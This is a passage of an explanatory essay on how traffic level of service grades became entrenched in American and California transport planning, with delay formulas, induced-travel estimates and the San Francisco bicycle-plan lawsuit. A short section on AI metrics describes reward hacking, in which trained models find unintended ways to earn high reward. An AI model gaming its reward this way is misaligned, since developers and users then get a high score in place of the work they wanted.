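# Replacing entrenched metrics, from traffic level of service to AI objectives

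## What is level of service, and what does it measure?

Level of service (LOS) grades how freely motor traffic moves on a road or through an intersection, from A, where drivers travel at whatever speed they like, to F, where they sit in a queue. The letters date from the 1965 edition of the *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference for calculating how much traffic a road can carry. Engineers use the grade to size roads, judge signal timings and estimate how a new building will affect traffic on the streets around it. The National Academies' *Traffic Capacity Level of Service* (2025) surveyed the transport departments of the fifty states and the District of Columbia, and all 41 that replied use LOS. Some governments also wrote the grade into planning and environmental law. California later replaced it in environmental review with vehicle miles traveled (VMT), the total distance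 that vehicles drive.

Level of service is a metric, a defined way of turning a situation into a number or grade. It is also a proxy, a metric that people use in place of something that matters but is harder to measure, in this case how well a road serves the people who travel on it. A threshold is the value of a metric that triggers a rule, a duty or a decision. A metric becomes entrenched when laws, contracts, tools, training or past decisions depend on it, which makes it hard to change even for people who know its faults. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure used as a target tends to stop measuring well, because people who have to hit the target find ways to improve the number without improving what it stood for.

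### From three capacities to six grades

Before the Second World War, engineers could not agree on how many cars a single lane could carry. Most published estimates came from the formula C = 5,280V/S, where C is cars per hour, V is speed in miles per hour and S is the average distance in feet from the center of one car to the center of the next. The estimates differed in their values for S, which most writers derived from reaction times and braking distances without measuring real traffic. According to the Bureau of Public Roads' *Highway Capacity* (1949), the results varied so much that they confused the engineers who tried to apply them.

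O. K. Normann, an engineer at the Bureau, preferred to time cars on the road. Multilane highways almost never filled up in those years, so he could not wait for one to reach capacity. According to Kittelson's *Historical Overview of the Committee on Highway Capacity and Quality of Service*, Normann instead placed a recorder at each end of a short stretch of road and computed the speed of every passing car. He found that the closer one car followed another, the smaller the difference between their speeds, and he took the gap at which the difference disappeared as the gap at capacity. That gap was about two seconds at about 35 miles per hour, or 1,800 cars per hour in each lane.

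Normann chaired the committee that produced the first *Highway Capacity Manual* in 1950. The manual defined three capacities. Basic capacity was the largest number of passenger cars that could pass a point in an hour under conditions as close to ideal as could be attained. Possible capacity was the largest number of vehicles that could pass under the actual conditions of a given road, with its bends, narrow lanes and trucks. Practical capacity was the largest number that could pass before traffic grew dense enough to cause "unreasonable delay, hazard, or restriction to the drivers' freedom to maneuver". Designers most needed the practical figure, which was the one that depended on opinion. According to the Bureau of Public Roads text, individual judgment decides what counts as unreasonable, and that judgment depends largely on how much other vehicles limit a driver's speed.

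This scheme was awkward because a road could exceed its practical capacity every working day. John Kemp, one of five Bureau engineers who drafted the next edition, explained the remedy to a Kentucky audience in 1964. His *Synopsis of the Revised Highway Capacity Manual* reports that people had difficulty understanding how traffic could keep exceeding a capacity, whether it was called "practical" or anything else. Most of them took capacity to mean an upper limit, and after long deliberation the committee adopted that meaning. Each road would have one capacity, the old possible capacity. The manual would replace the practical figure with a range of volumes, each matched to a quality of service.

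The committee had voted for this idea by early 1963 without agreeing on how to carry it out. The five drafters worked out the grades. In the table below, the descriptions of traffic follow Kemp and the origins follow Kittelson.

| Grade | Traffic on the road | Where the grade came from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Free flow; drivers choose their own speed | A standard above practical capacity, after the New Jersey Turnpike's chief engineer asked for one suited to toll roads |
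| B | Stable flow; other traffic begins to restrict speed | Practical capacity in rural areas |
| C | Stable flow; most drivers cannot freely choose a speed, change lanes or pass | Practical capacity in the 1950 manual |
| D | Close to unstable flow; speeds are tolerable but can drop suddenly | The highest volumes that roads sustained day to day, notably California freeways |
| E | Volume at or near capacity | Possible capacity in the 1950 manual |
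| F | Forced flow; queues back up from a bottleneck | An afterthought, to cover every kind of breakdown |

The scale was a compromise among engineers. Two of its steps carried over older definitions, another met a toll-road operator's request, and none came from asking drivers where they would draw the lines between better and worse trips. The committee argued about it so fiercely that one of the drafters, Howard Hanna, remarked that its members seemed to believe God had created "the Heavens, the Earth, and Five Levels of Service". The manual came out in 1966 but has always been dated 1965.

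Ideally, Kemp reported, a letter grade would include a numerical value for each of several factors: speed and travel time, interruptions, freedom to maneuver, safety, comfort and convenience, and economy. Nobody had the data, so the draft used speed as the best measure then available, and its tables paired speed with the ratio of traffic volume to capacity. *Highway Capacity*, a paper that three Texas engineers, Keese, Pinnell and Drew, wrote for a traffic engineers' meeting in October 1965, called it an obvious weakness that most of the qualitative factors had no established relation to traffic volume. The longer list stayed in the book anyway. The Highway Research Board's *Subject Index to Highway Capacity Manual 1965* includes comfort, convenience, economy and safety among the factors that determine level of service.

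They also declined to say which grade was acceptable. Kemp told his listeners that the manual would help administrators, engineers and planners make policy decisions but would not make those decisions for them. Agencies have since chosen their own thresholds, which differ. Florida's target for state highways at peak hours is D in urbanized areas and C elsewhere, according to the National Academies review of state practice. Vermont aims for C on nearly all its roads, and Missouri accepts E in cities at the busiest hour.

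### How a signalized intersection gets its grade

The measure behind the letter grade now depends on the kind of road. Freeways are graded by density, the number of vehicles in a given length of lane, and urban streets by speed. For intersections with traffic signals, the 1965 manual used the load factor, the share of green phases that traffic filled completely. The current edition uses control delay. *Level of Service Definitions*, from the Town of Babylon, New York, defines this as the time a driver loses to the signal while slowing down, moving up in the queue, standing still and getting back to speed.

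An average control delay of up to 10 seconds per vehicle earns an A. B extends to 20 seconds, C to 35, D to 55 and E to 80, and F begins above 80. The City of SeaTac, in Washington State, also attaches a judgment to each grade, calling the delay at C acceptable, at D tolerable and at E intolerable.

Engineers usually calculate the delay from traffic counts and signal timings, which lets them grade a forecast as easily as a real street. They start with a lane group, one or more lanes that the method treats as a unit. The National Academies' *Reliability and Quality of Service Evaluation Methods for Rural Highways* (2024) sets out the current method as a sum of three terms. For a single signal with fixed timings, cars arriving at random and traffic no greater than capacity, the first two reduce to:

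Uniform delay = 0.5C(1 − g/C)² ÷ (1 − X·g/C)

Incremental delay = 900T[(X − 1) + √((X − 1)² + 4X/(cT))]

C is the signal's cycle length in seconds, and g is the effective green time within it. The lower-case c is the lane group's capacity in vehicles per hour, X is traffic volume divided by that capacity, and T is the period under study in hours, normally a quarter of an hour. Uniform delay is how long cars would wait if they arrived at even intervals. Incremental delay is the extra wait when they arrive in bunches or in greater numbers than the green can clear. The third term is the delay caused by any queue left over from earlier, and is zero in the example below. When volume exceeds capacity, the first formula uses 1 for X and the second uses its actual value.

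To grade the whole intersection, engineers take an average across the approaches, weighted by volume:

Average delay = (v₁D₁ + v₂D₂ + v₃D₃ + v₄D₄) ÷ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

where v is the hourly volume on each approach and D is its delay per vehicle.

This example uses an invented intersection with a 100-second cycle and no turning traffic. The main street runs east and west, with two lanes and 50 seconds of green in each direction. The cross street has one lane and 40 seconds of green in each direction. Each lane can release 1,750 vehicles per hour of green, so capacity in each direction is 2 × 1,750 × 0.5 = 1,750 vehicles an hour on the main street and 1,750 × 0.4 = 700 on the cross street. With 1,400 vehicles an hour heading east, X is 1,400 ÷ 1,750 = 0.8. Uniform delay is 12.5 ÷ 0.6 = 20.8 seconds and incremental delay is 3.9 seconds. Added before rounding, they total 24.8 seconds. The same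 steps give the other rows.

| Approach | Vehicles per hour | Volume ÷ capacity | Delay (seconds) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound | 1,400 | 0.80 | 24.8 | C |
| Westbound | 700 | 0.40 | 16.3 | B |
| Northbound | 665 | 0.95 | 52.8 | D |
| Southbound | 350 | 0.50 | 25.0 | C |

Multiplying each delay by its volume, adding the results and dividing by the 3,115 vehicles gives an average of 28.9 seconds, so the intersection gets a C.

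Suppose a new apartment building adds 70 cars an hour to the northbound lane. Volume there rises to 735, which is 5 percent over capacity, and delay rises from 52.8 seconds to 77.9. The average delay for the whole intersection rises to 35.2 seconds, and its grade falls to D after an increase of about 2 percent in total traffic. Where the local threshold is C, the developer may have to pay for mitigation, a change that reduces the harm, such as another lane. The northbound lane itself gets an F, because the manual's criteria, which TxDOT's *Results and Measure of Effectiveness (MOEs)* reproduces for engineers in Texas, give an F to any lane group with more traffic than capacity, however short its delay. The grade for a whole intersection depends on delay alone.

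Delay climbs steeply as a lane nears capacity, so a little extra traffic adds the most delay where roads are already full. The letter grades exaggerate some differences in delay and hide others. A delay of 34 seconds gets a C and 36 seconds gets a D, but so does 54 seconds. Traffic engineers have noticed this too, and Roess, Vandehey and Kittelson (2010), in *Level of Service*, asked whether the profession still needed the concept when it could produce so many direct measures of service quality.

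### What the grade leaves out

The average weights every vehicle equally, so a bus with forty people aboard counts as much as a car with one. Suppose twelve of the original 665 northbound vehicles were such buses and every other vehicle at the intersection carried only its driver. With the delays unchanged, the average person would wait 32.0 seconds, compared with 28.9 for the average vehicle. Transportation for America, an advocacy group, lists the number of people moved through a corridor as one alternative measure.

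That average leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, although they appear earlier in the calculation as obstacles. The full formula for the rate at which a lane can release cars reduces that rate for buses that stop near the intersection and for pedestrians and cyclists who get in the way of turning vehicles. In the simplified version in the National Academies guide to rural highways, each right-turning car counts as 1.2 through cars where few people walk, and as 2.1 where 800 or more cross in an hour. A busy crosswalk can therefore only lower the motor-vehicle grade. The manual now has separate methods for grading conditions for pedestrians, cyclists and bus passengers, but Transportation for America objects that these don't provide a way to decide which group should have priority when their interests conflict.

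The delay formula also ignores distance. A delayed driver counts the same whether home is two miles away or thirty. Nor does the formula measure whether people live near the places they need to reach, since it leaves out anyone who walks to a shop instead of driving across the county to one. It also omits safety, comfort and cost, which the committee had hoped to include in the 1960s. Because agencies commonly analyze peak periods, the letter grade may describe a street's conditions for only a small part of the day.

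Delay is still useful to measure, because an engineer adjusting a signal needs to know how long cars wait there. McCahill's *Moving from LOS to VMT is more complicated than it might seem* compares the grade to a patient's temperature, which is useful to a doctor but does not point to the right treatment. The D at the intersection above likewise shows that cars are waiting longer, but not whether it would be better to add a lane, improve the bus service, or leave the street alone.

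### Metrics in artificial intelligence

AI developers and regulators face the same kind of problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems and to estimate how they would perform on work far more varied than any test. A reward specification is the signal an AI system is trained to score well on, together with the rules or judgments behind that signal, and it serves as a proxy for what the developer wants. Goodhart's law applies especially to reward specifications, because training favors whatever raises the score. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking, in which models converge on unintended solutions that still earn a high reward, and warns that evaluators increasingly have to think about loopholes in their own tests. Regulators have also written thresholds into law, some of which depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer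 used to train a model. Companies and governments then build products, contracts and legal duties around these measures, which makes a poor one hard to replace.

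## What happens to a city that keeps driver delay low?

Suppose a city requires every intersection to earn at least a D, meaning an average delay of at most 55 seconds. Two developers each propose apartments for 200 residents, one on a vacant lot in a built-up neighborhood (an infill project) and the other at the edge of town. The figures below are invented. The first row shows a larger building that opened near the infill site a few years earlier.

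| Project | Delay before (seconds) | Delay after (seconds) | Grade | Below the city's minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier building, 400 residents | 46 | 54 | Stays at D | No |
| Infill project, 200 residents | 54 | 56 | Falls from D to E | Yes |
| Outlying project, 200 residents | 12 | 16 | Stays at B | No |

The infill project adds two seconds of delay and fails, while the outlying project adds four and passes, as did the earlier building, which added eight. Nearly all the delay at the downtown intersection predates the infill project, but its developer has to deal with it. The outlying intersection could take on another 39 seconds of delay before anyone had to act.

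California's environmental reviews followed this pattern, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evolving Use of Level of Service Metrics in Transportation Analysis*. Reviewers flagged infill projects that added relatively little traffic, because the streets around them were already congested. Outlying projects that added far more traffic to the road network went ahead because they caused no obvious congestion nearby. The department took this account from a 2016 presentation by the state planning office in charge of replacing the metric, which was not a neutral party, but the arithmetic above independently produces the same result.

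The test also leaves out the rest of the trip after the intersection nearest home. People who live at the edge of town may drive through a dozen more intersections on the way to work, adding a little delay at each but not enough to change its grade. Vehicle miles traveled counts the whole trip, so it can reverse the result for the two projects.

### What the developer does next

The infill developer can bring the grade back up to D by making more room for cars, perhaps with a turn lane. In a built-up area, that space often has to come from pedestrians. The U.S. Department of Transportation mentions narrower sidewalks and wider roadways as ways for urban projects to reduce their impact. Gary Toth of the Project for Public Spaces, quoted by Transportation for America, also lists removing street parking and limiting crosswalks.

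A smaller building could also pass the test. If each resident added the same amount of delay, a building for 100 people would leave the intersection at exactly 55 seconds, still a D. The other 100 people would need homes elsewhere, perhaps at the edge of town, where new buildings pass easily.

Cities meet the same obstacle when they try to redesign a street. Transportation for America gives an illustrative story of a town that wants a safer, more pleasant main street. Because the street is also a state highway, the state transportation department objects that the new design would slow traffic below the required grade, and it tells the town to widen and straighten the road instead. Engineers commonly forecast traffic 20 or 30 years ahead, so a street that works well today can fail the standard because of traffic predicted for 2050.

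Bus and bicycle lanes score badly for a similar reason. At the invented intersection in the previous section, 1,400 eastbound cars an hour shared two lanes and waited an average of 24.8 seconds. If the city gives one of those lanes to buses, the other can pass only 875 cars an hour. With all 1,400 cars in it, the same formula gives a delay of about 300 seconds, far into F. This result assumes that nobody changes route, travels at another time or takes the bus, although the lane is meant to get people to take the bus. It also leaves out the time that bus passengers save. In California, analysts presumed that transit and bicycle projects would slow cars and counted the slowing as a harm to transportation. San Francisco's bicycle plan, which spent years in environmental review, is the best-known example.

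### Why wider roads fill up

Widening a road often doesn't keep delay low, because drivers change their behavior when a road gets faster. If it did, the drawbacks described above might be justified.

Driving takes time as well as fuel, and people make a trip when it is worth the time and fuel to them. Suppose a new lane cuts a trip on a crowded road from 30 minutes to 25. People who would drive 27 minutes for that trip, but not 30, start making it, and their cars slow the road down again. Traffic stops growing when the trip takes long enough to put off the next person. The additional driving is called induced travel.

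Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, write the stopping point as an equation:

P(Q) = C(R, Q) ÷ Q

Q is the total distance people drive in a city, and R is the total length of its traffic lanes. P(Q) is the value to drivers of one more kilometer, which falls as they drive more. C is the total cost of all the driving, so C/Q is the average cost of a kilometer. New lanes lower that average cost, and Q rises until P(Q) equals it again.

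*Induced Travel Estimation Revisited* (Manville, 2024) attributes the additional distance to decisions such as switching from the bus to the car, going out instead of staying home, or driving to a better supermarket farther away. Over ten or twenty years, some people also move to the outskirts because the new road makes the commute bearable. As early as 1928, a Los Angeles transportation official complained that a new or widened street filled up at once with cars that had until then mostly stayed in their garages.

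After a road is widened, rush-hour speeds can fall again even if total driving in the region barely grows. The economist Anthony Downs explained in 1962 that a faster freeway attracts drivers who had been using other routes or traveling at less convenient hours, along with some people who had taken transit. The claim that widening a road greatly increases a region's driving therefore needs evidence other than the return of congestion.

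### How much extra driving?

Economists express the answer as an elasticity, the percentage change in driving that a 1 percent change in lane length causes. If e is the elasticity and a region adds 10 percent to its lanes, then:

Traffic per lane afterwards ÷ traffic per lane before = 1.1^(e − 1)

With an elasticity of 0, each lane carries 9 percent less traffic than before, but with an elasticity of 0.75, it carries only about 2 percent less. At 1, driving grows as fast as the road network, so each lane carries as much traffic as before.

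Duranton and Turner estimated the elasticity for interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas, using federal data from 1983, 1993 and 2003. Over those twenty years the average area's interstate lanes grew by about 12 percent, while the daily traffic on each lane nearly doubled, from 4,832 vehicles to 9,361. Those totals don't show whether the new lanes caused the extra traffic. Governments may build roads where they expect more traffic, which would make new lanes appear to add more traffic than they do. They may also build in declining places to support the local economy, which would make new lanes appear to add less than they do.

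The two economists made three estimates. Comparing metropolitan areas with one another, adjusted for population and geography, gave 0.86. Comparing each area's growth in lanes over a decade with its growth in traffic gave 1.00. Their preferred estimate, 1.03, uses instrumental variables, which are measures that predict how many lanes a place has but have no other connection to how much people drive there. They chose the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850, the railroads of 1898, and a 1947 plan for the interstates. Highway builders often followed the old routes, and the explorers could hardly have chosen them based on how much people would drive there 150 years later. The 1947 planners favored large cities, so the method works only after an adjustment for population.

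The margin of error around 1.03 runs from about 0.8 to 1.2. Using the instruments one at a time produced estimates from 0.75 (expedition routes) to 1.10 (the 1947 plan). Duranton and Turner also tried to trace the new traffic. They attributed 9 to 39 percent of it to households that drove more, 19 to 29 percent to trucks, 5 to 21 percent to people who moved to the area, and at most 10 percent to cars diverted from other roads. Even the highest of these figures add up to only 99 percent of the increase, so the size of the effect is better established than its sources.

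For other major urban roads, they found an elasticity of 0.67 to 0.89. They could only compare places with one another, because the historical routes did not predict where those roads were. This result is weaker, but it is closer to the case of a developer who pays for a turn lane on a city street. Even so, an average for a whole metropolitan area gives little guidance on the effect of one lane at one intersection.

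National totals are easier to grasp but are weaker evidence. According to Brookings' *Stop trying to solve traffic and start building great places*, the lane mileage of major urban roads rose by 77 percent between 1980 and 2014, while the national population grew by 41 percent and driving on those roads by 146 percent. Brookings attributes the growth in driving to induced travel. At an elasticity of 1, the new lanes would account for 77 percent growth. Driving per lane mile also rose by 39 percent, and something other than the new lanes must have caused that increase.

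Most later studies also found elasticities near 1. Manville reviews studies of 93 urban areas in Japan, 545 European cities, 101 American urban areas and the American states. The state study, by Hymel, used data up to 2015. Its instrument was different: the seniority of each state's members on congressional transportation committees, which brings in road money but has little to do with how much their constituents drive. In the Japanese study, roads to new places accounted for more of the extra driving than widened roads did. Chang and colleagues reworked Duranton and Turner's regressions in 2023 and found elasticities from about 0.8 in areas with the most driving to 1.45 elsewhere, though they could not rule out 1 for the busiest areas.

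### The dispute over the number

California now requires highway agencies to estimate induced travel, and a high estimate can make a project too expensive to build. A common tool is a calculator from the National Center for Sustainable Transportation, a university research group. It rests on simple multiplication:

Extra driving = percentage increase in lane miles × existing driving in the region × elasticity

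For 20 new lane miles of freeway around Riverside and San Bernardino, the answer is 100.9 million additional miles a year.

In 2023 the Southern California Association of Governments asked a panel of experts whether an elasticity of 1 was right for lanes for carpools and toll-paying drivers. Manville, who ran the meetings, reports that academics tended to accept the number, while practitioners tended to doubt it even for ordinary lanes. He sided with the academics. His conclusion was awkward for the association, which had paid for his report and has proposed a large network of carpool and toll lanes.

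The doubters point to older research with lower estimates, such as Robert Cervero's study of 24 freeway widenings in California. He put the elasticity at about 0.4, excluding traffic that economic growth would have brought anyway. In Access Magazine's *Induced Travel Studies Inducing Bad Investments*, he argued that earlier researchers had confused cause and effect, since heavy traffic also leads governments to build roads. Manville takes that problem seriously but thinks the historical instruments handle it better than Cervero's methods did. He also objects that 19 of the 24 projects were in just four counties, and that Cervero looked only at the widened freeways and the land beside them. When drivers leave a city street for a faster freeway, other drivers take their place on the street, and a study of the freeway alone doesn't count them.

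Practitioners often prefer travel demand models, which simulate all the trips in a region with and without a new road. One such model estimated that 16 lane miles of express lanes in Orange County would add 7.4 million miles of driving a year. The calculator's estimate for Riverside and San Bernardino is about eleven times as high per lane mile. The two projects differ in location and lane type, so the gap is not a fair test of either method, but it gives some idea of how much the choice of method matters. UC Davis ITS's *Let's be Honest About Highway Expansions* concedes that the profession may never agree on the best method.

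However, the models tend to underestimate how much driving faster roads add. Many account for changes in people's choice between car and bus but not in the number of trips they make, and very few account for changes in where developers build homes. Volker and Handy, in *Review of LA Metro's Proposed Induced VMT Estimation Methods*, conclude that effectively no travel model now in use in California can pass the state's own checklist for this purpose. Modelers can correct the estimates by hand, but the results then depend partly on who makes the corrections.

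An expert panel that advised Caltrans (2020), California's transportation department, noted that the calculator treats carpool lanes like any other lanes and does not cover rural highways. Damkowitch, Woodman and colleagues (2025), in *Engaging Policy Makers on the Topic of Rural Induced Demand*, quote the state's guidance that the elasticity method does not suit rural places where there is no congestion and none is expected. This fits the theory, because people have no reason to drive more if a new lane saves them no time.

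California currently uses an elasticity of 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other major highways. Caltrans' *Updated Estimates of Induced Travel Demand from Roadway Expansions* (2026) describes a review of whether those numbers hold for bridges and tunnels, whether to leave trucks out, and whether 0.75 is right for the state. The researchers were due to finish at the end of November 2026. Their findings could substantially change the estimates for particular projects, but they are unlikely to support the assumption behind many older traffic forecasts that widening a road in a congested city attracts no new driving.

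### The case for measuring delay

People spend a lot of time in traffic and dislike it. The average American household spent 161 person-minutes a day in cars in 2001, according to Duranton and Turner, and commuting is among the activities Americans enjoy least. A badly timed signal wastes some of that time whether total driving in the region is rising or falling.

The Reason Foundation's *Is Level of Service or Vehicle-Miles Traveled a Better Way to Measure* argues that level of service should remain the main measure of congestion because it helps engineers find bottlenecks and decide where to retime signals, add lanes or build underpasses. Total mileage can't do this, because the same number of miles could be driven in free-flowing traffic or in queues. The foundation also points to freight and home deliveries, which have to cross whole regions on main roads and can't switch to bicycles.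 These are good reasons to measure delay, but they don't show that a city should refuse a building because it would add two seconds of delay.

Some road projects do speed traffic up, at least for a time. Manville cites research finding that the gains lasted about a year in urban California and six years on highways between Dutch cities. Even the Dutch gains were worth only about 40 percent of what the highways cost. He expects more from adding a second lane to a one-lane road, where one broken-down truck can hold up everyone behind it.

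The extra trips are also worth something to the people who make them. If the 30-minute trip fell to 25 minutes and stayed there, existing drivers would save five minutes each. New drivers would gain between zero and five minutes' worth, because the trip was not worth 30 minutes to them before. If traffic then pushed the time back to 30 minutes, both gains would disappear. But this simple model ignores commuters' preferences about when they travel. Someone who used to leave home at six to avoid traffic and can now leave at half past seven is better off, even if cars at half past seven move no faster than before. Manville gives the example of a poor household that buys its first car and can now reach a job. Its driving adds to the region's total but may be worth far more than the harm it does.

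The ratio of these benefits to the costs depends heavily on how much induced travel an analyst counts. Volker, Kim and Hosseinzade (2026) recalculated this ratio for a California highway expansion under a range of assumptions. In eight scenarios it was lower than the ratio submitted to the state's transportation commission, and in four it was negative, meaning the expansion would leave people worse off even before counting its cost.

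Adding transit does not reliably reduce congestion either. Duranton and Turner found no evidence that more buses reduce driving. As with roads, they explain that when some drivers switch to the bus, others take the space they leave. They conclude that the main remaining option is to charge drivers for using busy roads at busy times. The two camps are closer on tolls than their arguments suggest. Cervero also favored them, and everyone on the Southern California panel agreed that much of the trouble over new toll lanes would go away if agencies could legally convert existing lanes instead.

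It is harder to say how much the grade contributed to American sprawl. Duranton and Turner compared cities by their highways, not by their delay thresholds, and found that metropolitan areas received interstate lanes with little regard to how much traffic they had. The pursuit of better grades therefore can't by itself explain which regions got the most highway. The Reason Foundation adds that Californians live far from work for many other reasons, including good schools, couples with jobs in different places, and the shortage of affordable homes in cities. But the grade makes that shortage a little worse when a developer halves a building to keep a D.

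## How did level of service become so hard to remove?

Grading streets by driver delay became very hard for American cities to avoid, even though federal law does not require it. The text of the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 (CEQA), which makes public agencies study and, where they can, reduce the significant environmental effects of projects they approve, did not require it either. From 1965 on, engineers, planners and legislators tied design standards, computer models, city plans, developer fees and finally a share of the gas tax to the grade. Most of them then had reasons to keep it whether or not delay was the right thing to measure.

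### From a manual to a condition of funding

Transportation for America says states adopted level of service quickly partly because the 1965 *Highway Capacity Manual* came out while they were building the interstates, and a grade for how freely cars moved suited that work. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) also put recommended grades in its design guide, the Green Book. The Federal Highway Administration uses the Green Book as its design standard for the main national highways, which made the recommended grades look official.

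The recommended minimum grades were only advice. Mooney (2016), in *Level of Service on the National Highway System*, told the Federal Highway Administration's field offices that no federal regulation or policy set a minimum grade and that engineers could use methods other than those in the Highway Capacity Manual. Yet opponents of street redesigns had sometimes cited the grade as a federal requirement, according to Smart Growth America's *Feds get out of the way of communities that want to design safer, more complete streets*.

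State transport departments depended on the manual most directly. The National Academies found that many adopted it as a design standard, and 28 have published their own guidance on using it. Illinois may build an interchange at an intersection if ordinary improvements would still leave it at E or F in the year engineers are designing for. A department that gave up the grade would need another rule for deciding how much road to build, and would have to defend it to everyone who wanted a different amount.

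Engineers also fitted their tools to the manual. Pennsylvania has its own default values for how quickly queues start moving and how large a gap drivers wait for at a stop sign. Florida publishes tables of how much traffic each type of road can carry at each grade, and Arizona accepts any software that uses the manual's methods. A consultant could therefore do a developer's traffic study in a form the public engineer checking it already understood. If the metric changed, the consultant would need new software and training, and the public engineer would have to learn to spot mistakes in an unfamiliar kind of study. Even new editions of the manual spread slowly. Illinois still uses the 1994 edition for two-lane highways, and Vermont's design policy refers to the 2000 edition.

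Many California cities wrote minimum grades into their general plans, according to VTA's *Revising Transportation Analysis Practices*, a guide from Santa Clara County's transit agency. A general plan sets a city's long-term development policy, and almost every local land use decision has to be consistent with it. A city that had promised a D at every intersection therefore had to amend its plan to accept an E, which meant public hearings and perhaps an environmental review. If voters had adopted the standard themselves, the council generally needed their approval to change it. Residents worried about traffic could hold the council to the standard, and would lose that power if it were removed. Cities had imposed this constraint on themselves, since state planning law does not require a city to avoid harming transportation, as the California Court of Appeal reaffirmed in *Coalition for Adequate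 Review v. City/County of San Francisco* (2013).

The grade also helped cities raise money. A city that charges developers for road work has to show how the charge relates to the traffic their projects add, in what planners call a nexus study. Suppose a city expects growth to add 4,000 rush-hour car trips and push an intersection from D to F, and a $2 million widening would keep it at D. The city can charge $500 a trip, so the developer of a building that adds 70 trips pays $35,000. If the city drops its minimum grade, it loses the reason for the widening and the basis for the fee.

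Constructing a new basis for charging projects was slow in San Francisco. In 2008 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) proposed counting the car trips a project would generate and charging for those instead of for delay. Jaffe (2011), in *The Transportation Planning Rule Every City Should Reform*, reported that three years later the agency was still working on its nexus study, with a planning commission hearing, a full environmental review and an ordinance to follow.

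Analysts had meanwhile been using level of service in CEQA studies since the 1970s. Jeffrey Tumlin, a transportation consultant, said in Streetsblog's *Paradise LOSt (Part I)* that the words "traffic", "congestion" and "parking" do not appear in that decade's CEQA legislation. Level of service came in through three lines of a checklist in the state's guidelines, which the governor's planning office wrote. CEQA left agencies free to use another reasonable measure, but courts had upheld the use of level of service many times over nearly three decades. City planners and the consultants who wrote their reviews relied on those rulings, and a city with a new method would have to win rulings of its own.

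Level of service gained its strongest legal basis in June 1990, when California voters passed Proposition 111. The measure raised the state gas tax from 9 to 18 cents a gallon, and the accompanying legislation required congestion management programs in urban counties. LA Metro's *I-405 CMCP Appendix G CTC CMCP Checklist* (2025) says the aim was to tie the new money to reducing congestion. LA Metro now calls the approach antiquated and expensive, but also credits the program as a pioneering attempt to plan by measured performance.

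The *2009 California Government Code*, as published by Justia, required each county program to set minimum level of service grades for all state highways and main roads. Once a road was in the system, nobody could take it out. The standard was lenient, since the minimum could be as low as E, or lower where traffic was already worse. If a road fell below its minimum, the city had to adopt a deficiency plan listing either the improvements that would restore the grade or other measures that would improve overall travel and air quality. A city that broke the rules and did not comply within 90 days of a notice could lose part of its gas tax money.

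Legislators saw some of the problems. They told agencies to ignore traffic from low-income housing, and from dense housing near rail stations, when determining the cause of a deficiency. They also offered $50,000 each for demonstration projects comparing level of service with standards that covered several ways of traveling, with reports due in 1997. From 1996, counties could opt out if enough of their local governments agreed. Orange County stayed in, partly because the data helped it meet federal planning requirements, according to OCTA's *Congestion Management Program*.

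### Four kinds of dependence

Legal reference is the easiest of these to see. When a statute, a general plan or a funding rule names the grade, officials have to use it until someone with the authority amends the text. Amending one text leaves the others in force, so a city could drop the grade from its own plan and still have to calculate it for the county's congestion program.

Past investment in tools and skills keeps a metric in use even where no law mentions it. Some of that investment carries over to a new metric. A travel model that forecasts where people will drive can estimate miles driven as easily as traffic on each street. Signal timings, counts of turning cars and the experience needed to convert them into seconds of delay are much less useful for estimating miles. The congestion law reinforced this dependence by requiring counties to keep uniform databases and approve the computer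 models that cities used. Planners for San Francisco's Van Ness bus line, described below, cited that law to explain why their forecasts of population and jobs had to stay within 1 percent of the regional ones.

People also want to compare new decisions with old ones. A developer who paid for a turn lane in 1995 will object if a competitor across the street pays nothing in 2005, and a county can't tell whether its roads are getting worse if it changes the measure every few years. A new metric has no past results to compare with present ones. However, the letter grades were less consistent over time than they seemed. The cutoffs moved even after the manual switched to delay for grading signals. Jason Henderson, a geographer at San Francisco State University, pointed out that an F used to begin at 60 seconds and that the 2000 edition put it at 80. Much of that change came from a new definition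 of delay, since the older figure counted only the time cars stood still. Planners therefore couldn't directly compare an F from the early 1990s with one from 2005.

Protection from lawsuits was probably the strongest reason to keep the grade in environmental review. A city that used the same method as its neighbors could cite years of rulings that accepted it, while a city that tried a better method might spend years in court as the others waited to see whether it won. Henderson described the grade to Jaffe as an incumbent that its challengers had to disprove, and he feared that opponents of new street designs would sue over whatever replaced it. Unlike any single city, the state could reduce this risk for every city at once, as it set out to do with SB 743 in 2013.

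### San Francisco's bicycle plan

San Francisco had more reason than most cities to give up the grade. In 1973 it adopted a transit-first policy, which tells officials to encourage walking, cycling and public transit when they make decisions about streets. Yet according to Streetsblog, when bicycle advocates in the early 1990s asked for space that cars were using, engineers told them that CEQA required the grade. At the end of 2003, in *Level of Service Methodologies*, the SFCTA found that its measures protected car traffic at the expense of everyone else and recommended changing them to fit the city's policies.

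The city was then preparing a new bicycle plan. In February 2005 its planning department decided that adopting the plan would have no significant effect on the environment, so nobody prepared an environmental impact report. On July 28 Rob Anderson, a local blogger and frequent candidate for office, sued with two groups, the Coalition for Adequate Review and Ninety-Nine Percent. The dates come from a timeline in the San Francisco City Attorney's *Herrera Moves to Lift Bicycle Plan Injunction to Protect Public Safety* (2009).

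*Court injunction against the Bicycle Plan* (2006), a post on Anderson's blog District 5 Diary, summarized the complaint that the city had planned changes to most of its streets without any environmental review. The plaintiffs could point to traffic as an impact that a review might find. Some bike lanes would replace car lanes, so drivers would wait longer at intersections. Longer waits meant a lower level of service grade, which the usual method treated as an environmental impact.

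In early 2006, while the suit was pending, the city's Board of Supervisors resolved that analyzing cars alone was not an appropriate way to judge environmental harm. But on June 20 Judge James Warren issued an injunction that stopped the city from carrying out the plan. The city could not add bike lanes, or change signals, signs, road markings or sidewalks for the plan. That November, a judge ruled that the plan needed a full review, Dawid (2006) reported in *Court Ruling Stalls San Francisco Bike Plan*.

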